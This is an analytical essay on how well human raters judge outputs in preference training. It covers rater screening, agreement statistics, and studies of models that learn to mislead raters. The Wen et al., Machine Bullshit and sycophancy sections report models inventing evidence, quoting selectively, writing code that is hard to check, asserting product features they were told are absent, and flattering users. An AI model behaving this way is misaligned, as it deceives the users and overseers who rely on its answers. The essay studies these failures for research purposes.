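InstructGPT had to follow almost any written instruction, from summarizing a news article to explaining code. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to label its training data (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The screening test focused on sensitive content. Candidates flagged toxic, sexual, violent or political material and ranked several answers by quality, and the researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive requests.

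The test suited the researchers' aim of finding people who would notice harmful outputs and respect the preferences of different groups, but it was weaker evidence of factual competence. The ranking task might have revealed labelers who could not follow a technical answer, but only if the sample included such answers and the researchers ranked them correctly.

Ouyang and colleagues relied mainly on the labelers' honesty to handle gaps in expertise. They generally told labelers to skip requests that were very unclear or that required knowledge the labelers lacked. Like the "can't tell" button in the robot experiments, this works only when people recognize that they can't judge an item. Labelers also had to guess what the customer who wrote a request wanted, usually without knowing where the customer meant to use the answer.

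Labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each request, which sped up the work because a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room. To save money, they usually had only one person judge each item.

The screened labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The researchers also hired a second group from the same companies, without screening them, to see whether people who had played no part in training would like the model too. These labelers agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. The higher rate does not show that they were better judges or that the screening failed, because people who notice different kinds of harm may disagree more often than people who notice none.

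### Were these raters competent?

In an online discussion about RLHF, a critic described it as workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, giving each item a few seconds' thought. A researcher who had worked on WebGPT objected that its contractors were well educated, had a 17-page manual, had to pass a trial, and spent ten minutes on each comparison with citations to help them. He estimated that about a third of the effort on WebGPT went into the difference between the critic's description and what the team did, or two-thirds counting the citations.

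The critic conceded that "seconds" should have been "minutes", but thought little else changed. Many Mechanical Turk workers also have degrees and receive long manuals, and ten minutes is still a short time to think about a hard question.

The researcher was right about the facts of WebGPT, and the correction matters because nobody can check a page of cited claims in a few seconds. But the raters' degrees, manuals and time spent don't show how accurately they judged. Ten minutes may be plenty to compare a claim with a quoted passage, but far too little to find out whether the passage is representative. Determining whether the raters were competent would require giving them items with known answers and counting their mistakes.

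### How to test a rater

Companies and researchers screen and test raters in several ways. A **qualification test** is a set of items that candidates must judge before they start work. **Gold items** have a known verdict, and a company mixes them in with ordinary items so that raters cannot tell when they are being tested. An **attention check** is an item that anyone who reads it will get right, such as an answer with a sentence in the middle that tells the rater to choose option B. **Repeated items** are pairs that a rater judges again later without seeing the earlier verdict.

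Attention checks and repeated items catch careless raters. A careful rater with a firm but false belief passes both, because they read everything and make the same mistake each time. Only a qualification test or a gold item can expose the mistake, and a short test does not do so reliably.

Suppose a candidate has to get at least 18 of 20 items right. If the candidate is right with probability p on each item, independently of the others, the chance of passing is

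190 × p¹⁸ × (1 − p)² + 20 × p¹⁹ × (1 − p) + p²⁰.

The three terms are the chances of exactly 18, 19 and 20 correct answers, and 190 is the number of ways to choose which two items the candidate gets wrong. Someone who guesses between two options almost never passes, and someone who is right 75% of the time passes about 9% of the time. Someone who is right 90% of the time passes about 68% of the time, so the test also turns away nearly a third of the good candidates.

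How many weak raters pass also depends on who applies. If nine in ten applicants are the 75% kind and the rest are the 90% kind, more than half of those who pass will be weak, even though each weak applicant had only a 9% chance of passing.

With 100 items and a pass mark of 85, the weaker candidate passes about 1% of the time and the better one 96% of the time. But at WebGPT's pace of ten minutes per comparison, 100 items take almost 17 hours. Gold items spread this time over the job. If one item in 20 is gold, a rater completes 100 gold items in 2,000 judgments, but by then the company has trained on many of those judgments.

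Agreement is cheaper to measure because nobody has to know the right answer. It can be misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters decide whether to approve each of 100 answers:

| | B approves | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A approves | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| A rejects | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 answers, which sounds impressive. But two people who each approved 90% of answers at random would both approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

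kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If the raters had each approved half the answers and agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.8. Kappa is low in the table because the two raters rarely agree about which answers to reject. They both rejected only 5 of the 15 answers that at least one of them rejected.

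When raters must choose between two answers shown in random order, they would agree about 50% of the time by chance. OpenAI's typical agreement rate of 73% therefore corresponds to a kappa of about 0.46, and 77% to about 0.54. Its labelers clearly weren't guessing, but their agreement was moderate.

### What agreement cannot detect

Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for mistakes that raters share. Suppose a child's dose of a medicine is 5 milliliters, or one teaspoon, but every rater believes that 5 milliliters is a tablespoon, which actually holds about 15. They will all approve an answer that recommends a tablespoon and reject one that recommends a teaspoon. Their perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, even though they approved three times the correct dose.

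The same problem affects OpenAI's figures. If two raters are each right with probability q, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². An agreement rate of 73% therefore fits raters who are right about 84% of the time and raters who are right about 16% of the time equally well, because swapping right and wrong leaves the formula unchanged. OpenAI's labelers were clearly not wrong most of the time about Reddit posts, which anyone can read, but on harder material only information beyond the agreement rate can rule this out.

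Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, so some of the disagreement was random error that voting could cancel out. Voting cannot correct the tablespoon error, because all the raters share it.

Gold labels would expose the tablespoon error if the person who wrote them knew better. If that person shares the error, the raters all pass and a pharmacist would fail, so gold labels measure agreement with whoever wrote them. Developers want this agreement when raters stand in for the designers, a role Coyne calls extension, and Stiennon and colleagues openly wanted it. But they doubted that researchers' verdicts should count as gold for more complex tasks, where people disagree about how a model should behave.

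Even for news articles, the reference summaries in a widely used dataset were a poor gold standard, and grading labelers against them would have penalized careful reading. Labelers preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary, which looked like a mistake, so the researchers examined a sample of 143 cases. In 20 of these, labelers had strongly preferred the opening sentences. Of those 20 reference summaries, 13 left out a key point and 10 included information that was not in the article. The labelers' written explanations made sense.

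Labelers who conform to flawed instructions can also pass the flaw on to the model. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to reward answers that admit uncertainty. They suspect that this partly explains why InstructGPT hedged even on simple questions. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. A labeler who approved such an answer may have been following the instructions.

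Raters can be tested on items with objectively checkable answers, such as a sum, a program with a thorough set of tests, or a dose listed in a medical reference. The gold label then doesn't depend on a researcher's taste, and a misunderstanding that all the raters share, such as confusing tablespoons with teaspoons, lowers their scores. This works well for raters who judge facts, and researchers in 2024 used it to measure raters' error rates before and after preference training.

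Testing raters on answers already known to be right or wrong works less well for the items on which developers most need raters, such as advice and long reports, which programs cannot check. A rater who finds the bug in a short function may still miss a misleading omission in a report. The score is only as informative as the test items are similar to the real ones, so a developer should match them in subject, length and difficulty. The developer should also count wrong answers approved separately from correct answers rejected. If 18 of 20 answers in a test are correct, a rater who approves everything scores 18 and passes without catching either wrong one.

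### Checks in preference datasets from 2025 and 2026

Some recent datasets require raters to check facts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 40 million preference pairs, of which people verified only a small part. The people who verified pairs had to use a search engine for factual questions and have a language model run the program for code. They could consult AI assistants but had to make the final judgment themselves.

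These rules go further than WebGPT's, because the annotator looks for evidence instead of relying on what the answer's author selected. The human verdicts also had more influence than their number suggests, because the researchers used them as the gold set for choosing between versions of a reward model and as examples to guide the language models that labeled further pairs. A misunderstanding common among the annotators could therefore affect the labels of many pairs that no person saw.

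*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* deals with people who judge answers to their own questions.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tests whether people prefer answers that draw on a chatbot's memory of them. Participants recruited through Prolific, an online research platform, compared answers to requests from their own ChatGPT history. The researchers excluded 151 of 972 judgments (about 16%) for failed attention checks, incomplete pairs of answers or other abnormal behavior.

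Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had originally called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". These rates are rough because they come from only ten people and 29 slight preferences. The participants were judging answers to their own questions, so misunderstanding the question is an unlikely explanation for the changed choices. Some may have had no settled preference to begin with.

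The researchers responded by testing their models only on the clear preferences. But Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward models did better when the training data included low-confidence judgments. They also found that removing the labelers who agreed least with others did not help.

Most of these checks are unavailable when ordinary users supply the preferences, for instance when ChatGPT shows two answers and asks which is better. Users understand their own requests better than any contractor, but a company can neither plant gold items among their questions nor make them judge the same pair twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose to take the two answers from models of different strength and watch how often each user picks the stronger one. In their model,

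chance of picking the stronger model's answer = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2),

where μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick it, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1. If μ is 70%, a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time has an attentiveness of 0.5.

A user's choices alone are not enough to estimate attentiveness (η) and μ separately. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time might be fully attentive while μ is 60%, or barely attentive (η = 0.2) while μ is 100%. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts judge a few dozen pairs to estimate μ, but users would then again be measured against a standard set by the developer's own people. The method also does not distinguish attention from understanding. A user who reads both answers closely but is swayed by the more persuasive one gets a high score if the stronger model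 is also the more persuasive.

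## Readers and programmers who approved more wrong answers after training (2024)

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether preference training changes outputs in ways that cause raters to make more mistakes. They showed people outputs from models before and after RLHF, without saying which were which, and compared their judgments with gold labels. People approved far more of the wrong outputs from the trained models, although those models had hardly improved at their tasks. A second research group later found serious flaws in how Wen and colleagues had trained the models, which limit what can be inferred from the result about ordinary preference training.

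### Correct, approved and rewarded

Wen and colleagues distinguish three scores for an output. R* is its correctness, which is what the developer wants. Measuring it takes experts without time limits or a thorough set of tests, which is too expensive for most training. R_human is the judgment a person reaches in the time available. R_train, the score used in training, is an automated estimate of that judgment, usually produced by a reward model.

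As with the robot hand, training can sometimes raise the proxy score through a trick rather than better work. People usually notice tricks that work only on the proxy. Wen and colleagues mention a summarizer whose barely readable text scored well on an automatic formula. They were looking for tricks that also work on people, which are harder to learn because the model has no contact during training with the people who will later judge it.

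### A story in three minutes, a program in ten

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. Each question originally had four answers. The researchers kept only the correct one, which several readers without time limits had established, and the wrong one that had attracted the most votes. The model had to choose between them and argue for its choice. Raters saw the question, the passage, both answers and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

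The programming problems came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic exercises with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test. Raters had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own inputs. The researchers disabled copying so that raters could not paste the code into ChatGPT.

Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the reading task. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments from an earlier experiment on debate. The general one was trained on about 39,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a request and choose between two models' answers. For the programming task, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that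 passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem.

The study used two small models, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, each with about 7 billion parameters. Each model learned its task from examples and then went through RLHF. The study compares each model's outputs before and after RLHF.

For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers through Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. They kept 35 after a trial of ten items, and dropped people who were wrong too often, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. For programming, they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept ten because the others had cheated or written careless tests.

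Raters gave their confidence that an output was correct in steps of 25 percentage points, and anything above 50% counted as approval. Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, so a reader who spent all three minutes on each verdict and was always right would earn $60 an hour. Programmers earned $9 for a correct verdict they were sure of and $1 for a wrong one they were sure of. They got $2 for answering "unsure", no more than for a wrong guess at 75% confidence, so the pay discouraged them from admitting doubt.

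### More approval without more correct answers

Raters judged both versions of each model on 250 questions per set-up, and no rater saw the same question twice. Training hardly changed how often answers were correct in any of the three set-ups, but it did change the raters' verdicts.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
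| Raters' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The error rate counts both kinds of mistake, approving a wrong output and rejecting a right one. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that were approved. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that differences in question difficulty would not distort the comparison. As a result, each false positive rate is based on only about 100 questions.

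Readers in the task-specific set-up were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than chance. Before training, they were not much better than chance. Part of this error comes from the scoring, which counted "not sure" about a correct output as a rejection. But that rule cannot explain why readers approved more wrong outputs after training, because "not sure" did not count as approval.

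Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the set-up, made more errors on the trained model's outputs, so the rise did not come from a few gullible people. Raters also tried at least as hard on these outputs. Readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, while programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

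A simple calculation shows what a higher false positive rate does to the value of approval. Suppose half of a model's answers are right and readers approve 80% of those. The 80% is an assumption, chosen to isolate the effect of false positives. With the rates from the task-specific set-up, the share of approved answers that are right is

before training: (0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.410) ≈ 66%

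after training: (0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.651) ≈ 55%.

Before training, an approved answer was 16 percentage points more likely to be right than an answer picked at random. After training, the advantage was only 5 points, so a developer who collects new ratings on the trained model's answers learns much less from them.

The assumption is probably generous. If half the answers were right, the reported error rates imply that readers approved only about 55% of the right answers before training and 48% after it. The share of approved answers that were right would fall from about 57% to about 42%, so a developer would do better to ignore the verdicts after training. These estimates are rough because the error rate and the false positive rate cover different sets of questions.

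### How the wrong outputs got through

Wen and colleagues also read the outputs alongside the raters' written reasons. In the reading task, the model invented evidence before and after training, but more convincingly after. On a question about the funding of open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong answer with made-up statistics, which convinced the reader.

Other arguments used selective quotations from the passage. One question was whether the Belphins, beings in one of the stories, are robots or aliens. Both versions of the model wrongly chose aliens. The reader who judged the untrained model's argument noticed that its quotation did not support the claim. The trained model quoted lines about the Belphins coming from beyond the stars, and its reader wrote that the argument provided the evidence needed. Those lines do appear in the passage, so exposing the mistake required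 knowledge of the rest of the story.

Training also removed signs that had helped readers catch mistakes. The untrained model sometimes started out defending one answer and ended up defending the other, or made an obvious error about cause and effect. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their errors were subtler. A reader who treated contradictions as a warning would have trusted more of these arguments.

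Something similar happened with code. Many raters first looked for lines likely to crash on unusual inputs, such as a reference to an item before the start of a list. The trained model wrote fewer of these. Its incorrect programs also had fewer helper functions (small named blocks that each do one job) and more tangled logic, which made them harder to read. Raters who could not follow the logic relied on their own tests, and the trained model's programs often passed all of them.

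In one case, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, and the trained model's program for the same problem passed 26.8%. The first program was neatly organized, so the rater could find the error in a helper function and rejected the program. The second passed every test the rater wrote. The rater approved the worse of two incorrect programs, partly because it was hard to read.

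### Time limits, small models and simple tests

The readers had the whole 3,700-word passage, but three minutes was too short to take in most of it, since reading it at an ordinary pace takes about fifteen. Their verdicts are weak evidence about raters who have an hour, and even WebGPT's labelers had about ten minutes per comparison. The time limit was the same before and after training, so on its own it explains why readers made many errors but not why they made more after training. More time might have reduced or eliminated the increase, but Wen and colleagues did not vary the limit or compare raters of different ability.

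The models were small even for 2024, and it is hard to tell which way this biases the result. A more capable model can get approval by answering correctly, which makes misleading raters less necessary, but it can probably also argue better for a wrong answer.

The programming result is partly due to the study's design, which rewarded programs for passing two easy tests and then had people who mostly write easy tests judge them. Wen and colleagues defend this proxy by showing that it correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as two raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and better than actual correctness did (0.49). The model also had no access to the raters' own tests during training. The proxy is therefore a fair imitation of these ten raters working for ten minutes. A developer with a thorough set of tests would use those instead, so the result applies best to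 code that only a hurried person checks.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, using the answer key and the full set of tests, the models gave more correct outputs and the false positive rate rose much less. Programmers became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Readers often answered "not sure", because training had rewarded the model's choice of answer but not its explanation. The extra false positives therefore seem to come from optimizing a flawed reward, not from reinforcement learning in general. Developers cannot use this remedy for most of what raters judge, because they have no answer key.

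### The stories the model could not read

The most serious objection is that text was missing from the reading model's input during training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran the study's code, planning to build on it, and noticed that the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they trace this to the missing text.

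The code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward models scored the question, the two answers and the argument without any of the story. The model usually could not find the right answer and the reward model could not identify it, but training could still make the arguments sound more convincing.

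This makes the set-up resemble the robot hand, with a reward model that could not detect whether the hand was holding the ball. Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues, who had contacted them, that the flaws in the reward models were intentional, since limited information is part of realistic human evaluation. This partly justifies the reward model's limits, because a person with three minutes can't check a long text either. It justifies the shortened stories much less, since a developer who wants a model to answer questions about a text would give it the full text. The original paper mentions neither limitation and presents its training as standard practice.

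Chandna and colleagues then fixed the set-up that used the general reward model. They gave both the model and the reward model the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original study it had slipped from about 52% to 50%. When they removed the story text but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as the reward score rose. The decline in the original study may therefore have depended on the older model or its prompts.

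They did not repeat the human study, so they do not know how often readers would approve the repaired model's wrong answers. A model can become more accurate and also more convincing when it is wrong. Suppose 72% of its answers are right, and readers approve 80% of the right answers and still approve 65.1% of the wrong ones. About 76% of approved answers would then be right, up from 66% in the earlier calculation, but only 4 points more than the 72% the developer would get by accepting every answer without raters.

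The critique also largely did not test the other two set-ups. The task-specific reward model had the same problem with missing stories, and Chandna and colleagues expect its result to be just as unreliable. For programming, they found that the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged dense programs, which could also explain why they were hard to read.

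Wen and colleagues' measurements of people remain valid. Readers with access to the whole story approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers from a model that training had made persuasive. The study shows that such a model can get paid, screened raters to approve wrong answers. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary preference training produces such a model, and its effect sizes should not be used to predict the results of a well-run company's training. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in practice.

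### An assistant that hides what it knows

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a model that sometimes did have the relevant facts. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of "bullshit", speech made without regard for its truth. In a simulated shop, an assistant helps a customer choose a product. The customer wants a certain feature but can see only the price. In some scenarios the assistant is told that the cheapest product has the feature, in others that it doesn't, and in the rest it is told neither.

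When its information showed that the feature was absent, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters claimed it was present in 11.8% of cases before RLHF and 67.9% after training aimed at the customer's immediate satisfaction. When the model had no information, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's internal beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that training had made the model less likely to report the facts without making it much more confused about them.

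Language models made these evaluations rather than people. One classified the assistant's claims about the feature, and another, OpenAI's o3-mini, checked the assistant's answers for four kinds of misleading language. Liang and colleagues compared o3-mini's labels with people's in two studies, with 1,200 and 300 participants. o3-mini matched the majority label 70 to 90% of the time, and every time when at least 80% of participants agreed. But participants agreed with each other only slightly better than chance, so on many answers the majority label was a weak standard for judging o3-mini. The results on product claims are stronger evidence because the researchers knew which features each product had.

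One of the four kinds is paltering, which means misleading someone with literally true statements, such as praising an investment fund's past returns while leaving out its high risk. Paltering became more common after training, and the researchers estimated that its harm to customers' choices nearly doubled. A rater who checks each sentence will not catch it, for the same reason that WebGPT's labelers could not detect a one-sided choice of citations.

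These results provide little evidence about whether people overlook mistakes they could find, because the simulated customers had no way to check the feature. They lacked information rather than time or expertise. The study adds to Wen and colleagues' work by showing that a model with the facts available may still learn to misreport them when approval depends on giving good news.

### When raters prefer agreement

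Some wrong answers win approval because they repeat what the user already thinks, which researchers call sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when preference training makes it more common. The paper considers requests that reveal a false belief, and sorts the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it.

If optimization works perfectly, the trained model gives an answer y with a probability proportional to

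(probability of y before training) × exp(β × r(y)),

where r(y) is the reward model's score and β measures how hard the developer optimizes. Agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(β × r) is higher among the agreeing answers than among the corrections.

Suppose raters choose an answer that agrees with a false belief over one that corrects it 70% of the time. As in the first section, the reward model then scores agreement 0.85 higher. If all answers of each kind score the same, every unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 7/3. A model that agreed with false beliefs 30% of the time before training would agree 50% of the time at β = 1, 70% at β = 2 and 84% at β = 3. Strong optimization can therefore make a model agree with false beliefs more often than its raters chose agreement. A model that almost never agreed before training would change very little.

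A majority preference for agreement does not always have this effect, because the strength of each preference matters. The learned score follows the logarithm of the odds. Imagine one agreeing answer and ten equally likely corrections. Raters prefer the agreeing answer to nine of the corrections 60% of the time, but the tenth is so clear that 99% of raters choose it. The average log-odds in favor of agreement are

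0.9 × ln(0.60/0.40) + 0.1 × ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 0.36 − 0.46 = −0.10.

Raters chose agreement in 54% of these comparisons, but the corrections have a higher average score, and weak optimization makes agreement less common. One correction that nearly every rater understands can raise the average more than several that most raters dislike lower it.

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions to which they added a user's mistaken guess or an unjustified "Are you sure?". For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correct answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The experiment involved no new human raters, so it does not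 show whether the people whose preferences trained the reward models missed the error or noticed it and preferred the more supportive answer.

The remedy depends on why the rater approved the wrong answer. A rater who shares the user's misconception needs better knowledge, while one who recognizes the mistake but rewards kindness needs a clearer standard. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the first problem is worst when people rate answers to their own requests, because the person with the false belief is then also the judge.

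### The withdrawn GPT-4o update (April 2025)

ChatGPT users rate answers to their own requests by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

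*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, which weakened the influence of its other reward models. A user who clicks thumbs up may have understood both the request and the reply, and may have enjoyed the reply, but can't yet know how the advice will turn out a week later.

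The incident shows that training on approval can make a widely used product worse, which experiments on small laboratory models cannot show. But the approval came from ordinary users, and Chandna and colleagues point out that optimizing for users' reactions differs importantly from optimizing for hired annotators' verdicts. Nobody measured false positives as Wen and colleagues did, so the incident can't be used to estimate how often paid raters approve errors.

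OpenAI also had testers try the model before release. It asked them to concentrate on tone and style and gave them no explicit instructions about sycophancy. Some said the model seemed slightly off, but the company released it because users in its trials had liked it.

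## Google's instruction to rate prompts outside one's expertise (2024)

In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that Google had changed the rules for contractors who rate answers from Gemini, its AI assistant. The contractors worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by Hitachi. Until then, they could skip a prompt if they lacked the "critical expertise" to rate it, for instance in coding or mathematics. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes the new rule: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors now had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they didn't know the field.

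Raters could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it had harmful content that required a signed consent form to evaluate. One contractor objected, saying they had thought "the point of skipping was to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better".

Google spokesperson Shira McNamara replied that raters give feedback on "style, format, and other factors" as well as accuracy, in a statement quoted in Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024). Google told Engadget that the change should not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters would judge only the parts they understood. It also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a new benchmark that tests whether answers are accurate with respect to material supplied with the prompt. The benchmark helps little when a user asks a medical question and supplies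 no material.

The new rule has some merit, because under the old one a prompt that nobody on the team felt able to judge might have received no rating. A person without medical training can tell that an answer ignores half the question, or that a patient would not be able to follow it. A doctor might miss the second problem. Whether such ratings do harm depends on how Google uses them.

### Whether the ratings train Gemini

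McNamara said that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, in aggregate, help Google measure how well its systems work. This suggests that GlobalLogic's raters evaluated Gemini without training it. But Google's *An overview of the Gemini app*, last updated five months earlier, describes training with a reward model and says that evaluators' feedback on Gemini's answers "becomes part of the Gemini learning process".

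The two statements may both be true. Ratings that train a reward model affect Gemini only indirectly, so the word "directly" could allow for that use. Or GlobalLogic's ratings might be used only for measurement, while other people supply the preferences for training. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) describes a GlobalLogic worker who graded and rewrote answers and drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products. So some of the firm's work did go into training, but this doesn't show whether the ratings did.

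Google's technical documents don't settle it either. The model card for Gemini 2.0 Flash, from around the time of the rule change, lists human preference data among the training material, as do the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* and Google's later summary of Gemini's training data (2026). These entries don't identify the raters or their qualifications. The *Google Transparency Report* from CRFM, a research center at Stanford University, gave Google a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires its data.

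Even ratings used only for measurement can influence a model. If Google compares two versions of Gemini by average rating and releases the higher-rated one, raters who can judge only style will favor the version with better style.

### Medical answers and tight deadlines

Later reporting suggests that raters continued to judge subjects they didn't know. Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army* summarizes a 2025 Guardian investigation, which found that raters without special expertise had to verify answers about architecture, astrophysics and medicine. One rater, whose tasks covered chemotherapy for bladder cancer, felt pressure to work faster. She imagined someone who had just been diagnosed "googling what I'm editing". Google again replied that the ratings do not directly affect its models.

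Contractors complained about having too little time before the rule changed. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* relays a Bloomberg report that contractors reviewed answers from Bard, as Gemini was then known, "at breakneck speeds". SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* is a first-person account by someone who rated answers for other outsourcing companies, without knowing whose model it was, and also had too little time to do it properly.

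These are workers' accounts, and none of them measures how many wrong answers the raters approved. They do show how a lack of expertise and a lack of time can combine. A rater who knows nothing about chemotherapy could look up the drug in a medical reference if she had an hour, but under a tight deadline she has little to go on except how the answer reads.

### Rating only the parts one understands

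The instruction to rate the parts one understands makes sense if each part gets its own score. If the rater has to choose one answer overall, she bases her choice only on the parts she can judge, and the record doesn't show that she left out the rest.

To see what a reward model learns from such choices, suppose that every answer is either polished or plain, and either right or wrong. The reward model adds up two features:

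score = s × polish + a × accuracy,

where polish and accuracy are each 1 or 0. Raters who can judge only style choose the polished answer 80% of the time, whether or not it is right, and guess when both answers are equally polished. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the best fit is s = ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 and a = 0. A polished wrong answer therefore scores 1.39 and a plain right answer scores 0. Training on these scores teaches a model to polish its answers and gives it no reason to make them right.

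Adding some specialists helps only if there are enough of them. Suppose that specialists choose a plain right answer over a polished wrong one 90% of the time, while other raters do so 20% of the time. If a share m of the ratings comes from the other raters, the right answer wins

0.9 × (1 − m) + 0.2 × m

of the comparisons. This falls below half when m exceeds 4/7, or about 57%. Under the old rule, raters who recognized their limits would have skipped these pairs, and the specialists' choices would have decided them.

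Coyne recommends separate verdicts on style and accuracy, which avoid the problem without discarding anyone's work. Raters leave the accuracy verdict blank if they can't judge it. The developer fits a style score to everyone's verdicts and an accuracy score to the specialists' verdicts alone. If specialists identify the right answer 90% of the time, its accuracy score is ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20 higher than the wrong answer's.

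| Source of the score | Polished, wrong answer | Plain, right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall choices of raters who can judge only style | 1.39 | 0 |
| Everyone's style verdicts plus specialists' accuracy verdicts | 1.39 | 2.20 |

The equal weights in the second row are an assumption. A developer might instead learn the weights from raters' overall choices, but if those raters can judge only style, accuracy will again get a weight of zero.

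The note Google asks for could serve the same purpose at lower cost. A developer could send every pair with a note to a specialist, or use the rating only as a judgment of style. If the developer ignores the note and trains on the overall choice, the result is the one in the first row of the table. Neither Engadget nor Android Authority reports what Google does with the notes. Like the old right to skip, a note covers only the gaps a rater is aware of.

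### Confident answers and hidden errors

Real raters do notice some errors, so the example is exaggerated. An older experiment, reported in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), gives an idea of how much style influences their verdicts. Native English speakers hired through Prolific judged news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from several language models. One group marked each output for ten kinds of error, while another rated its overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, far more than factual errors or statements that misrepresented the request.

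In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or with authority. To estimate the true error rates, they checked 300 outputs themselves for each kind of error. The hired workers generally missed factual errors, and missed more of them in the assertive outputs. The workers reported more factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Across all outputs, ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68.

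The correlation alone doesn't show which caused which, since a good answer may also sound more assured. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is better evidence, though the researchers knew what they were looking for and admit their checks were not strictly unbiased. The subjects were everyday ones, so many workers could probably have found the errors by looking things up. The experiment therefore shows that people rely on tone when checking takes effort, and they probably rely on it at least as much when they lack the knowledge to check.

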